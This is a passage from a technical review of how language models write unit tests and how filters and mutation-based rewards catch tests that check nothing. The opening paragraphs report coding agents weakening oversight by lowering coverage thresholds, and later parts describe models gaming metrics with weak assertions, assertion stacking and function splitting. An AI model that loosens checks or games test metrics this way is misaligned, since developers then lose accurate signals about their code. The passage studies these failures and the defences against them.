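There is very little published evidence of agents doing this to meet a coverage threshold. The most concrete record is a pull request, *Adjust code coverage thresholds to match vitest config* (pheuberger, 2026). Its branch name begins with "claude/increase-code-coverage", and its description links to a Claude session. But the pull request lowered the project's thresholds from 80% to 45% for lines and statements, 60% for functions and 75% for branches, and its description lists no new tests.

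The stated reason was consistency with the settings of vitest, the project's testing tool, which already contained the lower numbers. The project's owner merged the change. The public record doesn't show what the owner had asked for or whether coverage had been below 80%, so the change may have been a sensible correction.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* lists lowering a coverage threshold as one way to weaken oversight. It reports severe cases of weakened oversight in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection, but gives no separate figure for coverage.

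The large studies of agents' tests could easily have missed changes to coverage exclusions and thresholds. Banik and colleagues searched only test files, but exclusion comments are usually in the code under test, and thresholds are usually in settings files. Milanese and colleagues analysed only Java code and removed all comments before measuring the changes.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents an explicit target of running every changed line of code in their tests. After each step that changed code, a separate tool reran the agent's tests and listed the changed lines that had not run. The researchers tested four models on three collections of long programming tasks. The main results include no reports of agents tampering with the coverage measurement. The target came from the researchers' tool, so lowering a threshold in the project's settings would presumably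 have had no effect. The coverage reports had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests the finished code passed.

The agents did find an easy way to improve a different score. They often split functions that the tool reported as too complex into smaller ones. When the researchers reversed such splits in their analysis of three of the four models, by merging functions used only once back into the code that called them, at most 46% of the measured improvement remained.

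## Filters that reject tests which check nothing

A program can detect a test without assertions in a fraction of a second, but Meta left this check to the engineers who reviewed TestGen-LLM's tests. Detecting assertions that check too little is harder. The filters that need the least computation only analyze the test's code. Others run the test against altered code or trace which lines affect its assertions. These filters catch many tests that coverage would accept, but all of them accept a test that precisely asserts a wrong value.

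### A linter with 37 rules

*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a linter, a program that searches code for known bad patterns without running it, to screen the tests used to train coding agents. An agent receives a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The tests compare the copy's output with the original's, and the pass rate decides which attempts a model later learns from. If the tests check little, bad copies pass and the model learns from them.

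A language model writes these tests as well, guided by coverage. After each round, the system shows it code that has not yet run, and it stops when the tests reach 80% coverage or the rounds run out. Empty tests could also reach that target, so Yang and colleagues keep a test only if it meets four conditions:

1. It passes on the original program.
2. It gives the same result when it runs a second time.
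3. It fails on a dummy program that produces no meaningful output.
4. It triggers none of the linter's errors.

The linter also issues warnings, which flag a test for review but do not exclude it. These are its 37 rules by group, with examples:

| Group | Errors | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Test structure (5 rules) | no assertion; an assertion that is always true | none |
| Oracle strength (8) | the only check is an exit code of 0; the test looks for a generic word such as "success" | the test looks for a text fragment under 15 characters; a file exists, but nothing checks its contents |
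| Control flow (8) | the test catches its own failure and carries on; assertions run only if some condition holds | one assertion accepts either of two results |
| Stored expected output (3) | the test writes the expected output itself, or never compares anything with it | none |
| Stability (3) | the test depends on the network, the clock or unseeded random numbers | none |
| Supporting files (2) | the test skips itself when a file is missing | none |
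| Access to the program (3) | the test reads the original source code | none |
| Output comparison (3) | none | the test requires an exact decimal number or a fixed order |
| Organisation (2) | none | signs of coverage chasing; no description of what the test catches |

A program usually returns an exit code of 0 when it finishes without an error, so a test that checks only this code relies on the implicit oracle. The rule on coverage chasing checks a test's name and text for wording that suggests it was written to raise coverage. The rule only gives a warning, which seems sensible because such a test may still check something useful.

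Shi and colleagues ran Panta, a test generator that uses coverage feedback, 3,580 times. In 1,073 of those runs, it delivered a placeholder whose only assertion was `assertTrue(true)`. Such a file can compile and pass, but a linter rejects it.

Yang and colleagues show their filter's effect on part of one project, Violet. None of its tests passed the linter at first, but 98.3% did by the fourth round. The share that passed on the dummy program fell from 1.41% to zero. The linter therefore flagged far more tests than the dummy program did. Across all 1,648 projects, the final collection contains 665,512 tests with an average coverage of 73%.

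A linter recognises only the patterns that somebody wrote a rule for. This test for the shipping function would probably satisfy it:

```python
def test_large_order():
    assert shipping_fee(60) == shipping_fee(60)
```

The test contains an equality check, but it compares the function with itself, so it would accept any fee. A dummy function that always returns None exposes the problem, because the two sides are still equal and the test passes. The dummy does not expose the assertion that the fee "is not None". That test fails on the dummy, as the filter requires, so the filter keeps it.

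The system also returns each linter error to the model with a suggested fix. This lets the model repair tests that only need a better assertion, but a model could learn to make the smallest change that removes the error.

### Emptying a method

Extreme mutation works like the dummy program, but replaces one method at a time. Niedermayr and colleagues introduced it in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016). They record which tests run each method, then remove all of a method's logic and rerun those tests. If every test still passes, they call the method pseudo-tested. They skip one-line methods that only read or set a value, because these are too trivial to test.

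A method that returns a value must still return something. *Descartes* (2018), which presents a tool for this kind of testing, replaces the body with a fixed value and gives the example of 0 in one copy and 1 in another. For the shipping function, the two copies would be:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    return 0

def shipping_fee(total):
    return 1
```

Set A passes on both copies because it has no assertions. Set B also passes on both, because neither 0 nor 1 is None. Set C fails on both, because it expects a fee of 5 for an order of 10 and a fee of 0 for an order of 60. The method therefore catches the weak assertion that the dummy program missed, and it needs only two altered copies of the function.

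Pseudo-tested methods are common even when people wrote the tests. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which a median of 10.1% of the methods examined were pseudo-tested. These studies examined existing test suites, but a test generator could apply the same rule to each new test.

*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) describes a method that checks the number of arguments and throws an exception if it is wrong. Six tests ran the method, but all of them supplied enough arguments, so removing the check made no difference. Branch coverage would also have shown that no test triggered the exception. In another project, the tests ran 62 methods that handle image metadata, but no assertion specified what the metadata should be, and coverage cannot show that an assertion is missing.

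Extreme mutation is a coarse filter. Niedermayr and colleagues count a method as tested if the tests fail for either replacement value. The single assertion "60 gives 0" is enough for the shipping function, because it fails when the function always returns 1. But it still passes when the function always returns 0 and every order ships free. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* calls such a method partially tested, which is a stricter and more useful label.

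### Checked coverage

Checked coverage, which Zhang and Mesbah also measured, is the share of a program's statements that influence an assertion. Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, compute it with dynamic slicing. Their tool records which variables each statement reads and writes while the tests run. It then works backwards from each assertion to collect the statements that produced the checked value, the statements that produced the values those statements used, and the conditions that caused them all to run.

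For set C, the trace for "60 gives 0" starts at `return fee`. The fee came from `fee = 0`, which ran because `total > 50` was true. The line `fee = 5` doesn't count, because the program overwrote its value. The trace for "10 gives 5" does include `fee = 5`, which supplied the result. Together the two assertions depend on all four lines in the function's body, so checked coverage is 100%. Set A runs the same lines but has no assertions, so its checked coverage is 0%.

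The trace for an order of 10 leaves out the condition, even though the customer pays 5 only because it was false. Schuler and Zeller acknowledge that dynamic slicing does not follow the consequences of a branch the program did not take. It also gives no credit to a common kind of test that passes when the code throws the expected exception.

Their clearest example is a test in Jaxen, a Java library for finding parts of XML documents. The test passes a list of valid paths to a parser and ignores the results. It runs 83% of the parser's statements, but its checked coverage is 0%, and it would pass even if the parser returned nonsense. Adding one assertion that the result is not null raises checked coverage to 65%, although the test would still accept nearly any wrong result. A generator rewarded for checked coverage could therefore earn most of the reward with weak assertions. Set B for the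 shipping function has 100% checked coverage, the same as set C.

Checked coverage is a better measure of missing assertions than ordinary coverage. In seven open-source Java projects, statement coverage averaged 67% and checked coverage 43%, though some of that gap arises because the tool cannot trace values through code outside Java. When Schuler and Zeller removed three quarters of the assertions, checked coverage fell by an average of 23% and mutation score by 14%.

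Slicing can be slow. The tests for Apache Commons Lang, one of the seven projects, run in 33 seconds, but recording and tracing them took more than four hours. On four of the projects, checked coverage was faster than a mutation tool that uses few kinds of mutant, and on the other three it was slower.

Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026), in *Where Tests Fall Short*, compared slicing with a finer version of extreme mutation that removes or replaces a single statement at a time. They ran both on 30 Java classes, whose tests executed 1,480 statements:

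| | Dynamic slicing | Removing single statements |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per class | 273 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Executed statements reported as unchecked | 459 (31%) | 67 (5%) |
| Median mutation score of the reported code | 76% | 32% |

Removing statements was faster than slicing and pointed to code where the tests missed most mutants. Slicing reported many more statements, but the tests often caught mutants in them. Few statements appeared in both lists, so one method cannot simply replace the other.

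An example from the same study shows why they disagree. A function builds an XML element from a name and some content, and its test checks only that the result contains the closing tag `</message>`. Every executed line helps build the text or determines whether it is built, so slicing counts them all as checked. But the test would still pass if the line that adds the content were deleted.

### Forcing a branch the other way

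Even if code influences an asserted value, a mistake in that code may not make the assertion fail. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) tests this directly with a tool, Veritas. For every branch the tests take, Veritas forces the program to take the other one and checks whether a test fails. This needs an altered program for each outcome of each decision, or 51,382 in total for the 11 Java projects in the study.

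The tests covered 32,944 branch outcomes, but 18.2% of these could change without any test failing. Even among methods with full coverage, a third had at least one such outcome. In a library for command-line options, tests covered all eight outcomes in a method that describes an option as text. Seven of the eight could change without any test failing, because the tests checked only that the text existed and began with a fixed prefix.

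Rahman and colleagues also compared their method with slicing. They found that 19% of the outcomes slicing counted as checked could change unnoticed. Slicing also missed many outcomes that the tests did check, partly because it cannot trace code that the program skipped.

A test can be useful without adding coverage. In one example, a method reports whether two time intervals touch, and its existing test tries one pair that touches and one that overlaps. A new test with two intervals that are far apart covers no new branch, but it detects two changes to the method that the existing test misses. It also catches a realistic mistake, writing "at most" where the code should require equality. TestGen-LLM's coverage-increase filter would discard this test.

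A change that goes unnoticed does not always mean an assertion is weak. The researchers examined 22 such cases by hand:

- In 11, the change made no difference for the inputs that the tests used, so the tests needed other inputs.
- In two, the result did change but no assertion checked it.
- In eight, the change did not affect any relevant result.
- One was a measurement error.

A filter that required tests to catch every change would therefore reject some good tests. It would also accept some tests that check nothing, because a test without assertions still fails when a change crashes the program. Of the mutants that an ordinary mutation tool would report as killed in these projects, tests detected 26.3% only through a crash.

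### Counting only what assertions catch

Shi and colleagues leave crashes out of the score. Their framework, BlindSpotEval, separately examines the inputs a test chooses, the paths it exercises and the results it checks. Oracle Strength, the measure for the last of these, changes what a function returns by adding 1 to an integer, flipping a Boolean or adding text to a string. It also replaces a thrown exception with one of a different type.

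A test gets credit if an assertion then fails, but not if the test merely crashes. For a changed exception, a test also gets credit if it handles the original type but not the new one. Set B for the shipping function would score 0, since fees of 5 and 6 both pass its check that the fee is not None. Set C would get full credit.

The researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B write tests for 895 complex Java functions. With four prompting methods, this produced 14,320 tests, of which 10,329 ran successfully and went on to the three measurements:

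| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| **Inputs:** the test tries true and false where it can | over 93% |
| the test tries null (no object) | 34.8% |
| the test tries an empty text or list | 38.8% |
| the test tries a negative number | 23.8% |
| **Paths:** the test notices if a default case does nothing | 31.2% |
| the test notices if a catch block, which handles an error, does nothing | 10.0% |
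| **Checks:** assertions notice a changed return value | 84.2% |
| assertions notice a changed type of exception | 62.5% |
| assertions notice changed contents of an object | 32.5% |

The assertions were strong on average. They were weaker for objects, where the models often checked that an object existed but not what it contained. However, the result for objects is based on only 163 cases.

The 84.2% also applies only to behaviour that the tests reached. A test that never causes an error cannot check how the function handles one, which lowers the path score but not the assertion score. For these models, missing inputs were a bigger problem than empty assertions, and a filter that rejects tests with poor assertions does not add the missing inputs.

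Coverage also often fails to reveal missing inputs. Suppose a function begins by checking whether a text is null or empty. A test with an empty text makes the whole condition true, and a test with a normal text makes it false, so a tool that counts only these two outcomes reports full branch coverage even though no test has tried null.

A better prompt helped with some of this. GPT-5.4 tried null in at most 34% of the applicable cases when it received only the function and a request for tests, and in 66% when it wrote a plan first. With Panta and its coverage feedback, it tried null in 26%. Gemma, however, tried null slightly more often with Panta than with the other methods, so coverage feedback did not consistently reduce null testing.

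### What still gets through

These filters have different weaknesses, which are easiest to see on the shipping function. The table applies their rules to six sets of tests, all of which pass on the faulty code:

| Tests | Linter | Function always returns 0 or 1 | Checked coverage | Fee rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no assertions | rejects | rejects | 0% | rejects |
| B: neither result is None | accepts, perhaps with a warning | rejects | 100% | rejects |
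| Each fee equals the fee from a second, identical call | probably accepts | rejects | 100% | rejects |
| "60 gives 0", written 100 times | accepts | accepts | 75% | accepts |
| C: 60 gives 0; 10 gives 5 | accepts | accepts | 100% | accepts |
| D: as C, and 50 gives 5 | accepts | accepts | 100% | accepts |

A test that compares the function with itself satisfies the linter and gets full checked coverage, but a filter that changes the function's results rejects it. A hundred copies of one correct assertion pass every filter except a strict threshold for checked coverage, and they check no more than a single copy. A filter could remove exact duplicates, but a generator could still test the same easy case repeatedly by varying the order amount slightly (61, 62, 63).

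Set D passes all these filters because its assertion that an order of 50 costs 5 is specific, depends on the code and fails when the fee changes. The filters all treat the current code as correct, as does ordinary mutation testing, which some researchers use as a training reward.

A generator can therefore satisfy all four filters with regression oracles alone. Running set D on a corrected version, as Charoosaei and colleagues did with planted faults, would expose the wrong fee, but a developer who doesn't yet know about the bug has no corrected version.

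## Replacing coverage with killed mutants and catching tests

Filters can remove tests that check nothing, but a generator designed to increase coverage will keep writing them. Meta's newer generator instead writes tests to kill particular mutants, and two groups of researchers have trained models with rewards for killed mutants. Meta has also begun to generate tests that are supposed to fail, to expose a bug in a code change before it reaches users.

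### Meta's mutants for a stated concern

Ordinary mutation tools swap operators and numbers mechanically and produce large numbers of mutants. Meta's Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH) produces only a few, each meant to resemble a kind of fault that Meta worries about. As Foster and colleagues describe it, the tool works like this:

1. Somebody describes a concern in ordinary language, using past bugs, user requirements or a regulation. In the first deployment the concern was privacy, and the examples came from faults found during development.
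2. A language model receives a class, its tests and an example of a past fault. It rewrites the class so that each method contains a similar bug.
3. ACH keeps the altered class only if it builds and passes all the existing tests, so the bugs that remain are ones no current test would catch.
4. It discards copies that are identical to the original and asks the model whether the others really behave differently.
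5. The model writes tests that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. A modified version of TestGen-LLM checks that they do, and that they pass reliably.
6. An engineer reviews each test and can look at the mutant as an example of what it catches.

Meta ran ACH on seven of its platforms, including WhatsApp and Instagram, in the last two months of 2024:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes | 10,795 |
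| Mutants written | 31,677 |
| Mutants that build and pass the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Of these, mutants the model judged different from the original | 4,660 |
| Tests that kill a mutant | 571 |

ACH produced tests for only 5.3% of the classes. Foster and colleagues estimate that it killed 15% of the mutants that behaved differently from the original code, while tests from TestGen-LLM killed 2.4%. The comparison favours ACH because it had access to the mutants. TestGen-LLM had tests for far more classes (32%), but 70% of the mutants it missed were in classes it had no tests for.

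Just over half of ACH's tests also added line coverage, although ACH was not designed to increase it. The old filter would have discarded the rest because they added no line coverage.

### What the engineers accepted

In a first trial, engineers accepted 27 of 30 tests. At two later events for WhatsApp and Messenger they accepted 140 of 191, or 73%, about the same rate as Meta reported for TestGen-LLM. They judged only 36% of the tests to be possibly or definitely related to privacy, so they must have accepted many for other reasons.

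Coverage was one of those reasons. During the first trial, engineers calculated the new tests' added coverage by hand and asked Meta to report it in future. Harman and colleagues add that engineers were more likely to accept a test they considered irrelevant if it raised coverage. The acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that killing mutants is the better goal.

ACH makes the review easier because the mutant is a mistake that the new test catches and every older test misses. The engineer no longer has to judge whether the test is likely to catch a future mistake, but still has to decide whether it should pass on the current code.

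### Hardening tests and catching tests

TestGen-LLM and ACH both produce what Harman and colleagues call hardening tests. A hardening test passes on the current code and would rightly fail on at least one possible faulty future version. Killing a mutant proves that such a version exists, but adding coverage does not.

A catching test fails on the current code. The failure either reveals a bug or is a false alarm. The programmer can't merge the test together with the change it was written for, because the test would fail, and so has to correct the change or dismiss the test.

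The easiest catching tests to generate are those that pass on the code before a change and fail on the code after it. For the shipping function, that can happen for several reasons:

| Test | What the change did | Pass before | Failure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gives 0 | "at least 50" became "more than 50" by mistake | right | right, a new bug |
| 50 gives 0 | the shop raised its threshold to 60 | right | false alarm |
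| 50 gives 5 | somebody corrected the faulty comparison | wrong | false alarm |

A tool that only runs the tests gets the same result in all three rows. The third row contains the fault-enforcing test. Harman and colleagues consider this the most misleading of the eight categories in their analysis, because the test passes while the bug is present and fails once it is fixed.

A mistake in entirely new code is harder to catch because there is no older version on which the test could pass. Catching it requires knowing what the new code should do. Harman and colleagues propose that a language model search for clues to this in comments, the title and summary of the change, and other documents, an approach they call "oracle scavenging".

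They give the example of a change titled "add location details to lookup query", with no further explanation. A generated test fails because it requires the location to be empty, as it was before the change. Even this short title shows that the failure is a false alarm.

A tool could use the same method to look for old bugs. It would delete a function, resubmit it as if it were new, and generate tests for it. But the function would have no fresh description of its purpose, so the model would have to look for that purpose in the project's history.

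### Meta's results with catching tests

Becker and colleagues built a system for the simpler case, in which a change breaks something that used to work. It generates tests in two ways. In the first, it treats the proposed change as a mutant and tries to generate a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new. In the second, a model infers the purpose of the change and lists what could go wrong. The model then adds each mistake to the old code as a mutant and writes tests to kill it. Finally, the system runs the tests on the proposed change.

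They compared both methods with Meta's existing generators, which work from the old code and know nothing about the change:

| What the generator aimed for | Tests that failed on the change | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|
| New line coverage (TestGen-LLM) | 0.9% | not reported |
| Killed mutants (ACH) | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Only a test that builds and passes | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| A difference between old and new code | 2.5% | 4.0% |
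| Mistakes suggested by the purpose of the change | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Replacing coverage with killed mutants made no visible difference here, although the first two rows are based on only 14 and 6 failing tests. Knowing the purpose of the code change helped much more. All these failures are candidates, and most will be false alarms.

From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the researchers contacted 41 engineers about a suspicious failure. Eight engineers confirmed a bug, and four of these bugs would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 messages, or 80%, were false alarms. Harman and colleagues had suggested requiring at least four correct warnings for every false one, but the actual ratio was about one correct warning for every four false ones.

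The rate would have been worse if people had not screened the candidates before contacting anyone. Almost all of the 600 failures they studied were false alarms, often caused by faulty stand-ins for other parts of the program or by tests that required a function to be called an exact number of times. A failure looked more promising if the code change was not meant to alter behaviour, as in a refactoring.

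Becker and colleagues also had language models judge the failures. Discarding those with the lowest scores reduced the number that people had to review by about 70%. The models were right about over 98% of the failures they marked as false alarms, but the researchers point out that this is unremarkable because nearly all the failures were false alarms.

They argue that engineers can tolerate many false alarms if each takes little time to dismiss. Their messages first describe the changed behaviour, for instance that an expression used to be true and is now false, and ask if this is expected, rather than opening with test code. Engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss a message about an intended change. Meta also limits the number of messages by testing only changes that another system flags as risky.

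By October 2026, *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had presented the approach as operating at full scale.

### MIST-RL: a reward for new kills

ACH and the catching system leave their language models unchanged. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, use killed mutants to train one. Their model writes one test after another, as in TestDecision, but each test earns its reward from the mutants that all the earlier tests missed:

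| Result of the test | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails on the correct code | a fixed penalty |
| Passes, but kills no new mutant | −0.5 × exp(position ÷ 10) |
| Passes and kills new mutants | a large share for the new kills, plus a small bonus for the quality of the assertions |

The penalty for a redundant test rises with its position in the suite, from 0.55 for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth. The model therefore learns to put its most useful tests first and then stop.

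The quality bonus favours exact comparisons and checks for exceptions over plain true-or-false assertions. Zhu and colleagues cap it to prevent "assertion stacking", where a model adds assertions just to increase its bonus. A test must also kill a new mutant before it receives any bonus, so an assertion that a result "is not None" earns nothing unless some surviving mutant returns None or crashes.

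Under CVeDRL's reward, an extra assertion on code that has already run can't pay off. In MIST-RL it can, provided it catches something new.

One example in the paper is a function that checks whether rotating a list can sort it. A mutant skips the rotation by exactly one place. Tests from CodeRM, Zhu and colleagues' starting model, used longer lists whose results did not depend on that rotation. The trained model used [2, 1], whose result does depend on it. Both kinds of test can run the same lines, so coverage would give little reason to prefer the second.

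On HumanEval+, the trained model killed 74.0% of the mutants with an average of 6.1 tests, compared with 45.5% and 7.6 tests for CodeRM. When the reward also counted mutants that earlier tests had already killed, the score fell to 65.1%. Without the penalty for redundant tests, the score stayed high, but the suites grew to an average of 14.2 tests.

The benefit was much smaller when the tests were used to choose the best of ten programs for each task. Tests from the trained model led to a correct choice on 48.8% of HumanEval+ tasks, and tests from CodeRM on 45.7%. HumanEval+ has 164 tasks, so the difference is five tasks.

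### Ockhamareto: no weight on coverage

*Ockhamareto* has the model write a whole suite at once and uses this basic reward:

> reward = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the correct code + 0.8 × mutation score

Coverage has no weight, because the researchers want to avoid encouraging "is not None" checks.

They train with GRPO, comparing eight test suites for the same function, and make two additions. One is a bonus for brevity, which a suite receives only if no other suite in the group performs better without using more tests, or uses fewer tests without performing worse. A short suite therefore gets no bonus if another suite of the same length performs better.

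The second addition gives each test its own credit, whereas with the ordinary method all the tests in a good suite share the credit. Suppose a suite has three tests, which are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants. Their average is 14, so the first test is 26 points above it and the others are 12 and 14 points below. Training uses half of each difference to make the words of the first test more likely and those of the other two less likely.

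The researchers compared four versions of a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,126 functions from ULT. They trained their own copy of MIST-RL for the purpose and counted only the first five tests in each suite:

| Version | Mutation score | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Tests that pass on the correct code | Tests counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5% | 21.6% | 20.5% | 27.6% | 2.53 |
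| Basic reward only | 18.9% | 31.0% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 3.43 |
| MIST-RL | 31.3% | 49.1% | 45.9% | 72.7% | 4.67 |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 63.1% | 62.7% | 68.8% | 2.60 |

Ockhamareto killed far more mutants than MIST-RL with 44% fewer tests. Counting only the first five tests favours Ockhamareto, since the other versions usually wrote 12 to 16. But its first test alone killed 33.3% of the mutants, more than MIST-RL's first five combined.

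The basic reward, shown in the second row, gives most of its weight to killed mutants, yet it raised the mutation score by only 4.4 points. Adding either the bonus for brevity or the credit for individual tests brought the score to 40% or slightly more. In this experiment, a better measure helped little until the training also indicated which tests had earned the reward.

The gains also held on real mistakes, when wrong solutions submitted by programming contestants replaced the mutants. Ockhamareto's tests rejected 44.6% of these solutions, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL's tests and 11.6% for the untrained model's.

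However, many of the tests are wrong. On ULT, 31% of Ockhamareto's tests failed on correct code. A 27-billion-parameter version killed more mutants (61.0%), but 40% of its tests failed.

The basic reward may contribute to this, because a wrong test lowers it only a little. Suppose a suite consists of one correct test that kills 40% of the mutants, which gives a reward of 0.52. A second test has an even chance of being right and, if right, would kill another 15%. If it is right, the reward rises to 0.64. If it is wrong and kills nothing, the reward falls to 0.42. The average is 0.53, so adding the test slightly raises the expected reward. This calculation leaves out the two additions, one of which penalises failing tests directly.

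A developer whose code is correct can delete the tests that fail, but if the code may be faulty, someone has to find out which failures come from mistakes in the tests.

### Does the improvement come from dropping coverage?

Ockhamareto's coverage roughly tripled even though its reward didn't include coverage. This is partly because a model that learns to kill mutants must also learn to write tests that run the mutated code. More of its tests also worked. Rewarding killed mutants instead of coverage therefore doesn't necessarily mean giving up coverage.

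But the experiments do not show that a coverage reward would have produced worse tests. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor *Ockhamareto* trained a matching model on coverage alone, so they could not measure how often "is not None" checks appear under such a reward.

TestDecision used a reward for coverage and reached a mutation score of 57.1% on functions from ULT, higher than Ockhamareto's 49.9%. The two figures are not comparable and don't show which reward works better, because the models, the selection of functions and the starting scores were different. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same functions with each reward, then count weak assertions as well as killed mutants.

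### Cost, equivalent mutants and crashes

Mutation scores took too long to compute for TestDecision's training. *Ockhamareto* reports cutting the time per suite from about 110 seconds to about one second by preparing the mutants for each function once and reusing them throughout training. Running the tests still took around 60% of the training time, and the evaluation left out functions with more than 500 mutants.

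Equivalent mutants waste some of this effort, and they are common when a language model writes the mutants. A quarter of the ACH mutants that built and passed were identical to the original code. Foster and colleagues examined 381 of the others by hand and found that 137 were equivalent. In 93 of the 381, the model had only added a comment, sometimes one describing a bug that the code did not contain.

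These comments also interfered with the detection of equivalent mutants, and the model used for this found only 47% of them. The figure rose to 96% once the researchers removed the comments and counted identical copies as detected. Engineers never see equivalent mutants anyway, because ACH shows them only mutants that a test has killed. In training, an unkillable mutant lowers the score of every suite for a function equally, so it does not change their ranking.

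Crashes are a more serious weakness, because they let tests without assertions earn part of the reward. If a mutant of the shipping function lacks the line `fee = 5`, the function crashes on an order of 10, so even set A kills the mutant. MIST-RL counts any failure on a mutant as a kill. Oracle Strength avoids this problem by crediting only failed assertions, and a training reward could do the same.

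### Four mutants of the shipping function

Take four mutants of the faulty shipping function that do not crash:

- "Exceeds 50" becomes "is at least 50".
- The comparison is the wrong way round, so small orders ship free.
- The fee for large orders is 1 instead of 0.
- The fee for small orders is 6 instead of 5.

The table shows how many of the mutants each test set kills and the basic reward it would get from Ockhamareto's formula. The last two columns give the same figures for the corrected function, where the first mutant changes "is at least 50" back to "exceeds 50". Each call counts as a separate test, and a test that fails on the original kills no mutants.

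| Test set | Faulty code: killed | Reward | Corrected code: killed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no assertions | 0 of 4 | 0.20 | 0 of 4 | 0.20 |
| B: neither result is None | 0 of 4 | 0.20 | 0 of 4 | 0.20 |
| "60 gives 0", written 100 times | 2 of 4 | 0.60 | 2 of 4 | 0.60 |
| C: 60 gives 0; 10 gives 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.80 | 3 of 4 | 0.80 |
| D: as C, and 50 gives 5 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 3 of 4 | 0.73 |
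| E: as C, and 50 gives 0 | 3 of 4 | 0.73 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

Sets A and C earn the same coverage reward but kill clearly different numbers of mutants. Rewarding killed mutants also creates an incentive to test an order of exactly 50, the only whole amount for which "exceeds" and "is at least" give different results.

With the corrected code, the reward correctly ranks set E first. With the faulty code, it ranks set D first, because the mutant that only D kills is the correct program. Set E, which exposes the bug, scores lower than set C, which has no test with an order of 50.

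MIST-RL and Ockhamareto treat the code they train on as correct. When it is correct, the model learns to check boundaries properly. But if a developer later gives the trained model a faulty function, it may still take the expected output from the code, as models did in the experiments on SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. ACH's mutants are probably less likely to fix a bug by accident, because a model writes them to violate a stated concern, but ACH's tests must still pass on the current code.

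Meta's catching tests would also miss this bug if the function had contained it from the start, because the system needs an older version that worked. But the system would detect the repair, because a test that expects a fee of 5 for an order of 50 would pass before the repair and fail after it. The system might then prompt the programmer to say whether the change from 5 to 0 was intended. The programmer could answer yes and keep the repair without working out whether the test or the code was wrong.
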